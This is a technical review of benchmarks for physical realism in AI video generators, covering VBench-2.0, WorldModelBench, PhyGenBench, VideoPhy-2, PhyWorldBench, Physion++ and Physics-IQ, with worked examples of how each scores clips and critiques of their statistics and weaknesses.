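VBench has no physics dimension apart from the claim about smooth motion. Its scores could still track physics indirectly, if models that make better-looking videos also show more realistic events. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *WorldModelBench* on eight models, including Kling, Luma and Mochi. They generated videos from their own prompts and first frames, then scored each video using both VBench's procedure and their own criteria, which cover violations such as objects passing through each other.

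WorldModelBench compared its scores with VBench's by computing a win rate for every pair of models, the share of prompts on which model A's video scored higher than model B's. The two benchmarks' win rates had a correlation of 0.69 when both scored frame quality, but only 0.28 when WorldModelBench's physics score was compared with all of VBench's dimensions together. Squaring the correlations shows that one benchmark's win rates account for 48% of the variation in the other's for frame quality and 8% for physics.

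Human raters found the frame quality acceptable in 81% of Luma's clips and 63% of those from the open version of Mochi, but the two models scored almost the same on physics, with 4.13 and 4.14 out of 5.

The 0.28 is imprecise because eight models make only 28 pairs, and each model appears in seven of them. Ties may also have lowered it, since a win requires a strictly higher score, the physics score is a whole number from 0 to 5, and most videos score near the top. But ties can't explain the whole difference. The frame-quality label is a yes or no, which produces even more ties, and it still reached 0.69. These results suggest that a VBench score is decent evidence about picture quality and very weak evidence about physics.

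Newer models haven't obviously closed the gap. *PVBench* (2026), which measures the plausibility of individual objects, found that models including MiniMax H3 generally scored lower on its physical dimensions than on its semantic and perceptual ones. This is only a hint that the gap remains, because scores on different dimensions don't share a common scale.

### What VBench-2.0 adds

In November 2024 Huang and colleagues released VBench++, which kept the same kind of scorers as VBench but added tests of trustworthiness and covered models that start from an image. Zheng, Huang and colleagues changed the scorers in *VBench-2.0* (2025). They argued that the best models were nearing the ceiling on many of the old dimensions, and designed 18 new ones in five categories, with about 70 prompts for each dimension.

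| Category | What it tests | Main scorers | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human fidelity (3 dimensions) | Bodies, faces and clothes | Detectors of deformed bodies, face matching, judge model | Kinds of deformity absent from the training images |
| Creativity (2) | Variety, unusual combinations | Image features, judge model | Whether the variety is any good |
| Controllability (7) | Changes, order of events, plots, camera moves | Judge model, language model, point tracking | Details the judge leaves out of its description |
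| Physics (4) | Mechanics, heat, materials, 3D consistency | Judge model, matching of image points | Small or brief violations |
| Commonsense (2) | Effects of actions, number of objects | Judge model, object detector | Errors that leave the count unchanged |

For long or complicated prompts, the judge model describes the video in words, and a separate language model decides whether the description matches the prompt. For simpler checks, the judge model answers several yes-or-no questions about the video directly.

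Three of the four physics dimensions use questions that GPT-4o, a language model, wrote in advance from the prompts. Zheng and colleagues had found that judge models handle terms such as "microgravity" badly, so they had GPT-4o describe only what should be visible, such as liquid floating in blobs. For a prompt about dry ice at −90°C, the question is whether the dry ice stays solid and keeps its shape, which it should, because dry ice turns to gas only above about −78°C.

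Before these questions, the judge model checks whether the video starts in the right state. If the prompt asks for a glass of water in space, for example, a video of one bubbling in a swimming pool fails. The score includes only videos that pass this check, which can distort a ranking. Suppose two generators make 200 clips each. One starts 180 correctly and gets the physics right in 108 of them, for a score of 60%. The other starts only 80 correctly and gets the physics right in 56, for 70%. The second ranks higher despite making about half as many good clips. Testers should publish the number of excluded clips next to the score.

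The judge is a small model, LLaVA-Video-7B. Inbasekar and colleagues warn that such judges tend to answer yes unless the failure is glaring. Each physics question describes the correct outcome, so every wrong yes raises the score. Asking several similar questions filters out random errors but does little to correct this bias. A simple safeguard is to include some clips with obvious errors and see how many pass.

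Software scores the fourth physics dimension, multi-view consistency, without a judge. It matches corners and textures between frames and counts the matches that fit a consistent shape. The score is that count, capped at 750 and divided by 750, times the speed of the movement, capped at 10 and divided by 10. A clip with 600 matches and a speed of 5 scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the same number of matches at double the speed scores 0.8. The multiplication keeps near-still videos from scoring high, but it also makes the score partly a measure of how fast the camera moves. A cup passing through a table would barely affect the score, since most of the matched points lie elsewhere in the scene.

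In the commonsense category, motion rationality covers actions without effects, such as biting an apple that stays whole or walking without getting anywhere. The judge answers questions such as whether the food got smaller. Instance preservation uses a detector to count the objects in each frame, so it catches two cups merging into one. It would miss a cup that vanishes as another appears, and it may wrongly report a loss when an arm briefly hides a cup.

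When VBench-2.0 launched in 2025, Zheng and colleagues scored four models, all of which have since been replaced by newer ones. The models ranked differently than on VBench, where Sora's total is about two points above CogVideoX-1.5's. On VBench-2.0, CogVideoX-1.5 beat Sora on mechanics by 80.80% to 62.22%, on materials by 83.19% to 64.94%, and on heat by 67.13% to 43.36%. The difference may come from prompt rewriting rather than understanding of physics, because the three models that did better on physics all used an external program to rewrite the prompts, while Sora used its own. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a well-written prompt can lead a model to a plausible outcome even if the model doesn't understand the physical law involved.

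Some of the new dimensions did not separate the four models because all four scored poorly. Scores for moving an object to a requested position ranged from 19.32% to 21.26%, and scores for complex plots from 10.11% to 12.42%. On motion rationality, Kling 1.6 led with 38.51% and the others scored about 34%. The motion rationality scores are all exact multiples of 1/174, which suggests 174 clips per model. With that many clips, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 5 points, so Kling's lead could be due to chance. The models' scores differed much more on camera motion (27.16% to 61.73%) and human anatomy (59.72% to 88.58%).

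A full run takes 3,209 videos, according to Inbasekar and colleagues. That is about half as many as VBench requires, but still a lot to generate for a team that wants to test each new version of a model.

### Screening robot videos for physical consistency

Teams that test a robot's control program inside a video world model need to know which generated clips they can trust. A clip in which a cup melts into the gripper is useless as a trial. *Reference-Free Assessment of Physical Consistency in World Model-based Video Generation* (Oh and Yun, June 2026) presents a method for finding such flawed clips without a recording of the same trial.

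The method borrows two metrics from WorldScore. For 3D consistency, the program DROID-SLAM reconstructs the scene and the camera's path from the video, then predicts where each visible point should appear in the next frame. The reprojection error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions. With a steady camera, a cup that changes shape gives a larger error than a rigid one. For photometric consistency, the program SEA-RAFT tracks pixels from frame to frame, and the metric is the average error in where they end up.

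Oh and Yun convert each error to a number of standard deviations above or below the average and combine the two:

$$\text{anomaly} = 0.67 \times z_{\text{3D}} + 0.33 \times z_{\text{photo}}$$

A clip one standard deviation worse than average in 3D and half a standard deviation better in photometric consistency scores 0.67 − 0.17 = 0.50, where higher is worse. The weights depend on how widely each metric's scores spread across a histogram, with more weight for the more concentrated metric. Oh and Yun treat concentration as a sign of reliable information, which is questionable because a few extreme outliers can squeeze all the other scores into a handful of bars without making the metric any better at finding bad clips. Scores from separate batches aren't directly comparable, because the scale depends on the other clips in the batch.

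They tested the method with OpenVLA, a program that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions, inside a world model called WorldGym. They generated 30 clips for each of five tasks and kept the ten with the lowest anomaly scores and the ten with the highest. GPT-4o judged whether the robot had succeeded. They also generated ten unfiltered clips per task for comparison. The table gives OpenVLA's success rate on a real robot and how many points higher or lower the rate was in each group of clips.

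| Task | Real robot | Unfiltered | Low anomaly | High anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eggplant into pot | 100% | −30 | −27 | −14 |
| Lifting the eggplant | 75% | −1 | −11 | +9 |
| Carrot on plate | 80% | −32 | −5 | −41 |
| Stacking two cups | 45% | +18 | +34 | +27 |
| Cup on plate | 95% | −19 | −13 | −25 |
| Average | 79.0% | −12.8 | −4.4 | −8.8 |

Oh and Yun conclude that filtering brings the simulated success rate closer to the real one. This fits the averages, which were 66.2% without filtering, 74.6% with it and 79.0% on the real robot. The results for individual tasks are less convincing, because filtering brought three of the five closer to the real rate and moved the other two further away. The average gap per task fell from 20 points to 18, and the carrot task accounts for all of that gain. On the cup-stacking task, filtering raised the estimate from 18 points too high to 34 points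 too high. The success rate for the clips with the most anomalies was also closer to the real average than the rate for the unfiltered clips, which is odd if the score picks out bad simulations.

The sample is also small. GPT-4o judged every clip ten times, which reduces the judge's errors but adds no new trials. With 50 clips in each group, the standard error of the 8.4-point improvement could be as large as 9 points. The real-robot figures come from only ten trials per task.

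The eggplant-lifting task shows a flaw in using physical consistency to judge success. If the arm misses the eggplant completely, nothing bends or smears, so the clip gets a good score. Oh and Yun acknowledge this and describe physical consistency as necessary but not sufficient for success.

A second part of the method locates errors within a single clip. It finds the frame where the reprojection error jumps the most and colours the pixels that moved furthest from their predicted positions. On the robot clips, the coloured areas matched places where an arm had deformed or thickened. On other videos, the technique often failed. A Sora clip of a woman walking in Tokyo has visible flaws throughout, but they are so steady that no frame stands out. In a clip of an apple deforming like jelly, the colours spread over most of the picture. A video altered by an editing model had a lower average error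 than the natural original, 0.143 against 0.187.

When Oh and Yun replaced a frame with a corrupted image, the tracking sometimes failed and gave an error of zero, the same value as a perfect match. It is therefore safer to treat a zero as a failed measurement and check the clip by eye.

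## Judging physics by questions and violation lists

The simplest way to grade a video's physics, having a judge model rate how realistic the whole clip looks, works badly. In *Towards World Simulator*, Meng, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested three existing scorers on generated clips. The best had a rank correlation of only 0.19 with human ratings. Two of the scorers accepted a clip of an egg bouncing off a rock like a rubber ball, because the motion was smooth.

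Four suites replace the broad question of whether a video obeys physics with narrower checks. PhyGenBench uses questions about one expected event per prompt, and WorldModelBench uses a fixed list of violations. VideoPhy-2 adds rules for each clip, and PhyWorldBench uses a checklist for each prompt.

### PhyGenBench: one law per prompt

Meng and colleagues' PhyGenBench has 160 prompts covering 27 physical laws. There are 50 prompts on optics, 40 on mechanics, 40 on the properties of materials, and 30 on changes such as melting and boiling. For example, a prompt about a piece of iron placed gently on water tests buoyancy, one about a kite above a calm pond tests reflection, and one about an egg thrown hard at a rock tests hardness. The prompts don't state the result, so the generator has to show the iron sinking, the kite's reflection or the egg breaking.

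Each prompt targets a single phenomenon, so a person or a judge model knows what to look for. Bansal, Peng and colleagues (2025) object in *VideoPhy-2* that generators often stray from their prompts. If the prompt describes a stone placed on the surface of a pool but the video shows one dropped from a height, the prepared questions still concern buoyancy, although gravity matters more. This is less of a problem for PhyGenBench than for harder suites, because its scenes are easy to generate. In a test of three generators, raters gave PhyGenBench clips an average of 0.80 out of 1 for matching the prompt, compared with 0.63 for clips from an older suite, VideoPhy.

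### How PhyGenEval scores a clip

PhyGenEval, the scoring procedure, first uses GPT-4o to write questions for each prompt, based on the prompt and the physical law it involves. It then scores the clip in three stages, each giving 0 to 3 points.

The first stage checks for the key phenomenon. Software finds the frame that best matches a description such as "the egg hits the rock". A vision-language model rates how well that frame and its neighbours fit the description, and whether the expected result is visible. For a gradual process such as melting, only the last frame counts. For a sudden event, the raw total runs from 0 to 3. A clip needs a total above 1 to earn one point, with further cut-offs at 1.5 and 2.25 for two and three points. A clip in which the egg reaches the rock but stays whole can get a raw total of 1 just for matching the description, so the first cut-off ensures it earns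 no points.

The second stage checks the order of events. A judge model answers one question about the frames up to the key frame, one about the frames from the key frame onward, and one about the whole sequence. Each correct answer earns a point.

In the third stage, a judge model grades the naturalness of the full clip on a four-point scale from "completely fantastical" (0) to "almost realistic" (3), using descriptions of each grade that GPT-4o wrote for that prompt. For the second and third stages, Meng and colleagues use both GPT-4o and an open model and combine the results.

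The final score is the average of the three stages, rounded down:

$$S = \left\lfloor \frac{S_{\text{key}} + S_{\text{order}} + S_{\text{natural}}}{3} \right\rfloor$$

In the paper's worked example, the clip scores 0 for the key phenomenon, 1 for order and 0 for naturalness. The average is 0.33, so the final score is 0. A generator's published score is its average over the prompts, rescaled to 0 to 1 or 0 to 100.

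Rounding down costs a clip up to two-thirds of a point, and not everyone does it. *SPAR* (2026), which presents a method for picking the best of several generated clips, prints the stage scores for some PhyGenBench examples. The totals fit rounding to the nearest whole number:

| Stage scores | Average | Rounded down | Rounded to nearest | Total in SPAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 1 | 1.33 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
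| 2, 0, 3 | 1.67 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3, 2, 3 | 2.67 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

If averages ending in .00, .33 and .67 were equally common, rounding to the nearest whole number instead of down would raise a generator's score by 11 points out of 100. That is larger than most gaps between current generators, so a tester should find out which rounding rule a published score used.

### PhyGenBench scores since 2024

The best generator in the 2024 paper was Runway's Gen-3, with 0.51, followed by Kling with 0.49. Those scores are history. Two papers from autumn 2026 give newer ones, on a scale from 0 to 100:

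| Generator | *PhyEvolve* (2026) | *SPAR* |
|---|---|---|
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | – | 65.8 |
| Wan 2.2 (5 billion parameters) | 66.7 | 63.8 |
| LTX-Video 2.5 | 64.6 | – |
| MiniMax H3 | 63.5 | 62.1 |

The differences between these scores are too small to rank the four generators. With 160 clips, the standard error of a generator's average can be as large as 4 points, and the highest and lowest scores in the table are less than 5 points apart.

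Some published comparisons also use old baselines. *PhysRAG* (June 2026) presents its score of 0.58 as a new state of the art, ahead of Kling at 0.49. But the Kling score is from 2024, and the unmodified Wan 2.2 in the table above scores higher than 0.58.

The highest recent score, 79.6, comes from PhyEvolve's own method, which uses the same MiniMax H3 generator. Before generation, language-model agents work out what should happen physically and write it into the prompt. This adds 16 points. Meng and colleagues found in 2024 that prompt rewriting fixed only a few simple errors, such as the colour of a flame. Generators have probably become better since then at showing an outcome that the prompt describes. As with other rewritten prompts, part of the score is then due to the language model.

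Optics was the strongest domain for every generator in 2024, and it still is for H3, which scores 78.0 there and between 54.2 and 59.2 in the other three domains. Reflections and colours are visible in a single frame, while sinking, melting and breaking happen over time.

### WorldModelBench: a list of five violations

Li and colleagues built WorldModelBench to test generators that developers present as world models, so its scenes come from areas where people might use one. It has 350 test cases, 50 in each of seven domains: driving, robotics, human activities, industry, nature, games and animation. For most cases, they took the first frame of a real video and used GPT-4o's description of what changes afterwards as the instruction.

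A clip can earn 10 points. Up to three are for following the instruction and two are for picture quality and steady motion. The other five are for physics, one for each violation that the clip avoids:

- Newton's first law: nothing moves without an outside force.
- Mass and solids: objects don't deform or distort irregularly.
- Fluids: liquids don't flow unnaturally.
- Impenetrability: objects don't pass through each other.
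- Gravity: nothing floats or otherwise defies gravity.

The scores come from a two-billion-parameter judge model that Li and colleagues trained on their human labels. The *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026), published in June with Alibaba's video model for robots, gives scores for newer generators. The table compares them with the judge's scores for OpenSora-I2V, the weakest model in the original 2025 paper.

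| Model | Instruction (of 3) | Newton | Mass, solids | Fluids | Impenetrability | Gravity | Physics (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSora-I2V (2025) | 1.42 | 0.98 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 3.84 |
| LTX-2 | 1.97 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 4.32 |
| Veo 3 | 2.52 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 4.80 |
| Wan 2.6 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 4.83 |
| Sora 2 | 2.21 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 4.84 |
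| Kling 2.6 | 1.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |

Three of the five criteria (Newton's first law, fluids and gravity) could hardly separate models, because even OpenSora-I2V, which distorted objects in 78% of its clips, earned almost full marks on them. Those three criteria alone gave it nearly 3 points.

The wording of the fluid criterion probably explains part of this. A clip of a car on a dry road contains no liquid that could flow unnaturally, so it passes. *PhyGround* (2026) weights each law by the number of videos to which it applies, and its fluid scores do differ between models. Veo 3.1 and the 27-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2 tie at 3.28 overall, but Veo 3.1 scores much higher on fluids (3.65), while Wan 2.2 scores slightly higher on solid bodies (3.23 against 3.12).

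The judge model is also more lenient than people. In the 2025 paper, human raters found violations of Newton's first law in 6% to 16% of clips, depending on the video model, while the judge flagged them in at most 2%. Some of the saturation therefore comes from the judge.

Small gaps between high physics scores mean little because so few violations remain. Across 350 clips worth 1,750 physics points, Veo 3's score of 4.80 corresponds to about 70 violations and Wan 2.6's 4.83 to about 60. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) gives standard deviations of 0.07 to 0.10 for the physics scores of three open models, more than twice the gap between Veo 3 and Wan 2.6. Those open models score between 4.35 and 4.50, so the physics score can still show improvement in weaker generators. The paper's method raised one of them, Cosmos 3 Nano, from 4.50 to 4.82.

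High scores on this list don't mean that the generators have mastered physics. Sora 2 and Veo 3 earn 97% and 96% of the physics points on WorldModelBench, but they score 0.69 and 0.68 out of 1 for physics on *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), a newer scorer that uses separate questions about objects, actions and physics.

Li and colleagues also offer a harder set, made of the 45 prompts on which five commercial models had the lowest average scores. Kling 1.5's score drops from 9.08 to 7.87 on this set. But choosing prompts this way is unfair to those five models, which lose 1.45 points on average, while the nine open models lose 1.03. A new model's score on the hard set should therefore not be ranked against the scores of the five commercial models.

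### Full marks when little happens

In the Qwen report, Kling 2.6 has a perfect physics score and the lowest instruction score of the 11 models. A model can easily get both scores because the criteria award physics points only for the absence of errors.

Suppose a generator receives a picture of a robot arm beside a cup, with the instruction to push the cup off the table, and returns the same picture for five seconds. Under Li and colleagues' scoring, the clip earns all 5 physics points because nothing in it moves without a force, deforms, flows, overlaps or floats. Frozen clips also do well on quality, as they do on VBench, so it can earn both quality points. It gets 0 for instruction following because the subject stays still, so it can score 7 out of 10. In the human ratings, six of the 14 models scored below 7, so a frozen clip with that score would have beaten them.

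A frozen clip can still break the gravity criterion, for example if the first frame shows a ball in the air and the ball stays there. But most starting pictures don't show an object in mid-flight.

Full physics marks and a low instruction score don't prove that Kling 2.6 makes nearly still videos, because a clip in which an arm smoothly picks up the wrong cup would get the same scores. A tester can distinguish the two cases by measuring motion in the clips with low instruction scores, or by watching twenty of them.

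Newer benchmarks use different methods to keep static videos from scoring well. In *MSBench* (2026), a test of videos with several shots, the judge model checks a list of possible failures before rating a video from 1 to 5, and a subject that should move but stays frozen counts as a failure. The paper's reason for the list is that free-form ratings saturate quickly, since most generated videos look plausible. *MiraBench* (2026), which covers robot videos, caps the physics score at 5 out of 100 when a clip has no measurable motion. Bansal and colleagues use an older remedy, counting only clips that both pass on physics and follow the prompt.

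### VideoPhy-2: actions, rules and a joint score

VideoPhy-2 starts from actions, whereas PhyGenBench starts from textbook laws. Bansal and colleagues chose 197 actions, 143 from sports and other physical activities and 54 involving objects, such as bending something until it breaks. A language model wrote 20 prompts for each action, 3,940 in total, often with several events in a row. The researchers kept 590 prompts, three per action, as the test set and used the rest to train an automatic scorer.

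People rate each clip from 1 to 5 on how well it matches the prompt, and again on whether it follows everyday physics. They don't see the prompt when rating physics, so a missing object can't lower that rating. The main result is the joint score, the share of clips with at least 4 on both ratings.

Bansal and colleagues decided against scoring physics only on the clips that match the prompt, because a generator that followed one prompt in a thousand and got the physics right in that one clip would score 100%. VBench-2.0's physics dimensions have the same weakness, since they leave out clips with the wrong starting state.

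The best generator in 2025, Wan 2.1, had a joint score of 32.6%, and 21.9% on a hard subset of 60 actions. Bansal and colleagues built that subset from actions on which another generator, CogVideoX-5B, had failed every time, which is why CogVideoX-5B scored 0% on it.

The suite's main addition is its rule annotations. A language model reads a description of each finished clip and writes three rules that the events should obey, such as "a tennis ball should follow a parabolic path". The rules therefore fit what the clip shows, even if it doesn't match the prompt. Annotators then mark each rule as followed, violated or impossible to determine, and add violations that the rules don't cover. The "impossible to determine" option keeps clips from earning points for rules that can't be tested on them, as clips without liquids do in WorldModelBench.

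Clips violated about 40% of the rules on conservation of mass and momentum, but fewer than 20% of those on reflection and buoyancy. PhyGenBench also found generators relatively strong in optics. These rates work better for comparing laws than for comparing generators, because the rules differ from clip to clip and a generator that produces simpler events may face easier rules.

In VideoPhy-2, the amount of movement in a clip had almost no correlation with its physics rating (0.002, compared with 0.14 between the physics and prompt ratings). Human raters therefore did not clearly favor still clips, at least for prompts that are mostly about action.

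Human ratings are expensive, so later papers use automatic judges. The choice of judge can reverse the ranking of models. *SPAR* and *PhyEvolve* both tested MiniMax H3 and the small Wan 2.2 model on the hard subset. *SPAR* used GPT-6 Sol as its judge, while *PhyEvolve* used an automatic evaluator under the protocol of NEWTON, an earlier system for planning videos. The table gives the share of clips that passed.

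| Generator | Paper | Prompt | Physics | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | SPAR | 70.4% | 86.5% | 59.8% |
| Wan 2.2 (5B) | SPAR | 35.6% | 73.3% | 27.2% |
| MiniMax H3 | PhyEvolve | 7.2% | 62.2% | 4.4% |
| Wan 2.2 (5B) | PhyEvolve | 10.6% | 37.8% | 7.2% |

H3's joint score is more than twice Wan's in one paper and lower than Wan's in the other. Each team generated its own clips, so different settings may explain some of the difference. But the two papers' PhyGenBench scores for H3 are only 1.4 points apart, so the judges are the more likely cause. Most of the disagreement is over whether the clip matches the prompt. A joint score from an automatic judge therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which judge produced it, and it isn't comparable with the human scores of 2025.

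Generators that avoid physics errors but often fail to match the prompt get a low joint score. In SPAR's results, Cosmos 3 Nano passes on physics in 83.3% of clips, almost the same as HunyuanVideo 1.5 at 83.9%. But Cosmos matches the prompt in only 18.9% of clips, and its joint score is 16.1%, compared with 53.3% for HunyuanVideo.

### PhyWorldBench: checklists and impossible physics

PhyWorldBench is the broadest of the four. Gu and colleagues divided physics into ten categories, from the motion of single objects to human and animal movement. Each category has five subcategories, and each subcategory has seven scenarios.

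Each prompt has its own checklist of yes-or-no standards. The basic standards cover whether the clip shows the right number of objects and the right event. The key standards cover the physical consequences that should be visible, such as a glass shattering when it hits the floor. A clip passes on physics only if it meets all the key standards. The main score is the share of clips that pass on both the basic and the key standards.

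PhyWorldBench's checklist requires something to happen, so a video that shows little change is much less likely to pass. If a glass falls and stays whole, no object has floated or passed through another, and WorldModelBench's violation list has no entry for the error. The clip fails on PhyWorldBench because the glass doesn't shatter. Gu and colleagues found this failure often. They wrote 20 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt describing a sudden change, such as a collision or breakage, and a softened version of it. The 12 generators succeeded on 22.1% of the sudden versions and 42.1% of the softened ones.

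In PhyWorldBench's 2025 test, Pika 2.0 led with 26.2%, and no other generator reached 21%. On the same benchmark, *PhyEvolve* reports 66.6% for MiniMax H3 but only 15.0% for the small Wan 2.2 and 16.5% for LTX-Video 2.5. All three score about the same on PhyGenBench, so PhyWorldBench is more useful for telling current generators apart. H3's 66.6% rises to 75.8% when PhyEvolve's language-model agents plan the prompt.

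One category contains prompts for impossible events, such as wine in a glass with reversed gravity. A clip passes if it shows the impossible event properly. Gu and colleagues included the category to test whether generators understand physics or repeat patterns from their training footage. In 2025 the best generator passed 4.2% of the time. One generator responded to the wine prompt with a still image, which failed the checklist even though it broke no physical law.

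H3 now passes 47.6% of these prompts, so generators can depart from familiar footage when the prompt requires it. It is less clear that passing requires an understanding of physics. A generator could learn to draw wine rising out of a glass without modelling how fast it should rise, and a perfect simulator of the real world would fail all of these prompts. Passing is better evidence that a generator follows instructions. The published averages are consistent with the category counting for a tenth of the overall score. At that weight, H3 would score about 69% overall without it. It makes sense to leave the category out when choosing a world model, but a film-maker may want to check it first.

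### How badly a clip breaks a law

None of the four suites measures the size of an error. A cup that falls from a table 80 centimetres high should land after about 0.4 seconds. With half the real acceleration it lands after 0.57 seconds, and with a tenth of it after 1.3 seconds. A judge might miss the first error and notice the second, but if it notices both, each video loses one point on WorldModelBench's gravity criterion, as does a video in which the cup never comes down. A developer could improve a generator from a tenth of real gravity to half and see no change in its score.

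The percentages are easy to misread for the same reason. A gravity score of 0.95 means that the judge saw no violation in 95% of clips, not that objects fall at 95% of the correct rate. In VideoPhy-2, a 40% violation rate for conservation of momentum means that clips broke 40% of the rules for that law, and a ball that bounces back slightly too fast counts the same as one that reverses direction in mid-air.

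PhyGenEval's 0-to-3 scale and VideoPhy-2's 1-to-5 scale separate mild problems from severe ones, but they reflect how obvious a problem is to a viewer. A melting face looks far worse than a cup that lands 20 centimetres from where it should, though the landing point matters more for a robot that has to catch the cup. Gao and colleagues class such suites as judgment-based and instead calculate quantities from the motion itself, as a law test does.

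## Comparing a prediction with a known outcome

A tester who has a recording or simulation of what happens next can check a model's prediction against it without relying on a judge's opinion. Four suites do this, but they compare different amounts of the outcome. Physion++ checks a single yes-or-no fact. Physics-IQ and RigidBench compare movement throughout the clip. WorldBench also compares movement, and its separate tests check physical constants such as the strength of gravity.

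### Physion++: will the red object hit the yellow one?

People who see a box sink into a sofa cushion expect it to be heavy when they lift it. *Physion++* (Tung, Ding and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models make similar inferences. In its simulated videos, the outcome depends on an object's mass, friction, elasticity or deformability, and the viewer can learn that property only from how things move.

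Each video opens with an inference period, in which the key object collides, slides or bounces. If this leaves the objects in the wrong places, a curtain hides the scene while the simulator rearranges them. One object then flashes red and another yellow, the objects start to move, and the video stops. The viewer has to predict whether the red object will hit the yellow one. There are nine scenarios:

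| Property | Scenario | What decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | Dominoes | Whether one domino in a row is light enough to topple and pass the fall on to the red one |
| Mass | Water push | Whether a jet of water moves the red object into or out of the yellow object's path |
| Mass | Collision | The same, with a rolling ball in place of the water |
| Elasticity | Wall | How far the red object bounces back from a wall towards a yellow mat |
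| Elasticity | Platform | Whether the red object bounces over a low wall, or stays low enough to pass through a slot in a tall one |
| Friction | Slide | How far the red object slides down a ramp |
| Friction | Collision | Whether the sliding red object stops where the yellow one falls |
| Friction | Cloth slide | How far a piece of red cloth slides down a ramp |
| Deformability | Roll | Whether the red object sinks into a sloping cloth or rolls off it |

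The test trials come in pairs. Tung and colleagues fixed the arrangement of objects and tried up to five values of the hidden property until one produced a hit and another a miss. If every value gave the same result, they dropped the scene. The two videos in a pair have the same first frame in the prediction period but opposite answers. A model that uses only that frame gives the same answer to both and gets one right, so it scores 50%. Each property has 96 pairs, or 192 test trials.

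The models first learned to predict how scenes develop, using 2,000 simulated videos per property. They then predicted how each test video would continue. A small classifier called the readout, trained on a separate set of 192 trials, converted the models' internal features into a yes-or-no answer.

Tung and colleagues also ran two control versions. The "without property" version cuts the opening frames that reveal the object's mass or friction, so a model that uses that information should become less accurate. The "fully observed" version continues until the object hits or misses, so the readout only has to recognise the outcome. The table gives the average accuracy over the four properties.

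| Model | Works from | Standard | Without property | Fully observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCVD | Pixels | 54.3% | 54.3% | 59.9% |
| ALOE | Separate objects | 53.4% | 52.5% | 55.5% |
| SlotFormer | Separate objects | 56.7% | 56.2% | 65.1% |
| DPI-Net | True 3D positions from the simulator | 60.2% | 57.5% | 92.2% |
| People | The video | About 60% | – | – |

These models are several years old, so their scores are out of date, but they show what the controls can reveal. Cutting the opening barely changed the accuracy of the three video models, which means they weren't using it. SlotFormer reached only 65% even when the video included the collision, so part of its problem was recognising collisions rather than predicting them. The accuracies may be slightly too high, because Tung and colleagues reported the best test result from any stage of the readout's training.

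DPI-Net scored 75.9% on mass in the standard version and 60.1% without the property. According to the appendix, the standard version gave DPI-Net the true property values as input, so the gap shows that it could use an object's mass. It doesn't show that DPI-Net could infer mass from the video, though the paper suggests it may have learned to. On friction and elasticity, even the true values didn't help.

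People scored only 60%, which is surprisingly low. Tung and colleagues recruited 200 people, 50 for each property, and each judged 32 videos. Because 60% is a low ceiling, they also checked whether models and people found the same trials difficult. SlotFormer came closest to people, with a correlation of 0.12 between its answers and the average human response, compared with 0.37 between two halves of the human group.

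Physion++ tests predictions read from a model's features, not generated videos, so it can't be used on a text-to-video generator as published. To adapt it, a tester would need a version of the generator that accepts long clips, since the videos last 13 to 20 seconds and some contain the curtain. The generator would continue each clip, and tracking software would check whether the two objects touch. The tester could check the tracker against the object outlines and collision records in the dataset. Generating several continuations per trial would show how often the generator predicts contact.

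The test doesn't work for image-to-video models. Both videos in a pair start with the same frame, so such a model would average 50% however good its physics was. Adding "the domino is heavy" to the prompt would give the model the fact it was supposed to infer.

### Physics-IQ: filmed experiments

Physics-IQ covers 66 experiments in solid mechanics, fluids, optics, heat and magnetism. In one, a rubber duck interrupts a row of falling dominoes. In another, a kettlebell drops onto a pillow, and a companion experiment uses a piece of paper instead. Motamed and colleagues filmed each experiment from three fixed angles in two takes, which gives 396 eight-second clips.

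The first three seconds of a clip are the input, and the last five are the known outcome. Models that accept video get the whole input, while image-to-video models get only its last frame. The researchers picked that frame by hand so that the event is under way but not decided. In the domino clip, the first domino has tipped but hasn't yet touched the second.

To compare the model's five seconds with the recording, software marks every pixel whose brightness changes by more than a threshold from one frame to the next. The result is a motion mask. Three of the four metrics measure the overlap between the real and generated masks, which is the number of pixels marked in both divided by the number marked in either:

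- Spatial overlap ignores time and compares every place where anything moved.
- Spatiotemporal overlap compares the masks frame by frame, so the timing has to match too.
- Weighted spatial overlap also counts how often each pixel changed, which separates a swinging pendulum from a ball that rolls past once.

The fourth metric is the average squared difference between pixel values.

Suppose a real cup's fall marks 1,000 pixels, the generated fall marks 800, and 600 of those pixels are the same. The two masks together cover 1,200 pixels, so the spatial overlap is 600/1,200, or 0.5. If the generated cup instead followed exactly the same path but started falling after the real one had landed, the spatial overlap would be 1 and the spatiotemporal overlap would be 0.

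Even two takes of the same experiment don't match perfectly. Their average overlaps were 0.678 for place, 0.535 for place and time, and 0.577 for the weighted version. The score divides a model's average overlaps by those of the real takes:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{v_{\text{place}}}{r_{\text{place}}} + \frac{v_{\text{time}}}{r_{\text{time}}} + \frac{v_{\text{weighted}}}{r_{\text{weighted}}}\right) - (v_{\text{pixel}} - r_{\text{pixel}})$$

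Here *v* compares the generated clip with the first take, and *r* compares the second take with the first. The pixel term has almost no effect. It took 0.3 points off the highest score on the original benchmark as of June 2026, which was 62.6 out of 100.

In the 2025 paper, VideoPoet scored highest, at 29.5, and Sora lowest, at 10.0, though other models have long since overtaken both. Despite its low score, Sora made the most realistic clips. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was given a real clip and a Sora clip together, it identified the fake only 55.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

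Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physical understanding across eight models, and concluded that the two are unrelated. With so few models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. Sora's low score also reflects camera movement as well as physics. It often changed the camera angle despite instructions, and when the camera moves, nearly every pixel counts as motion.

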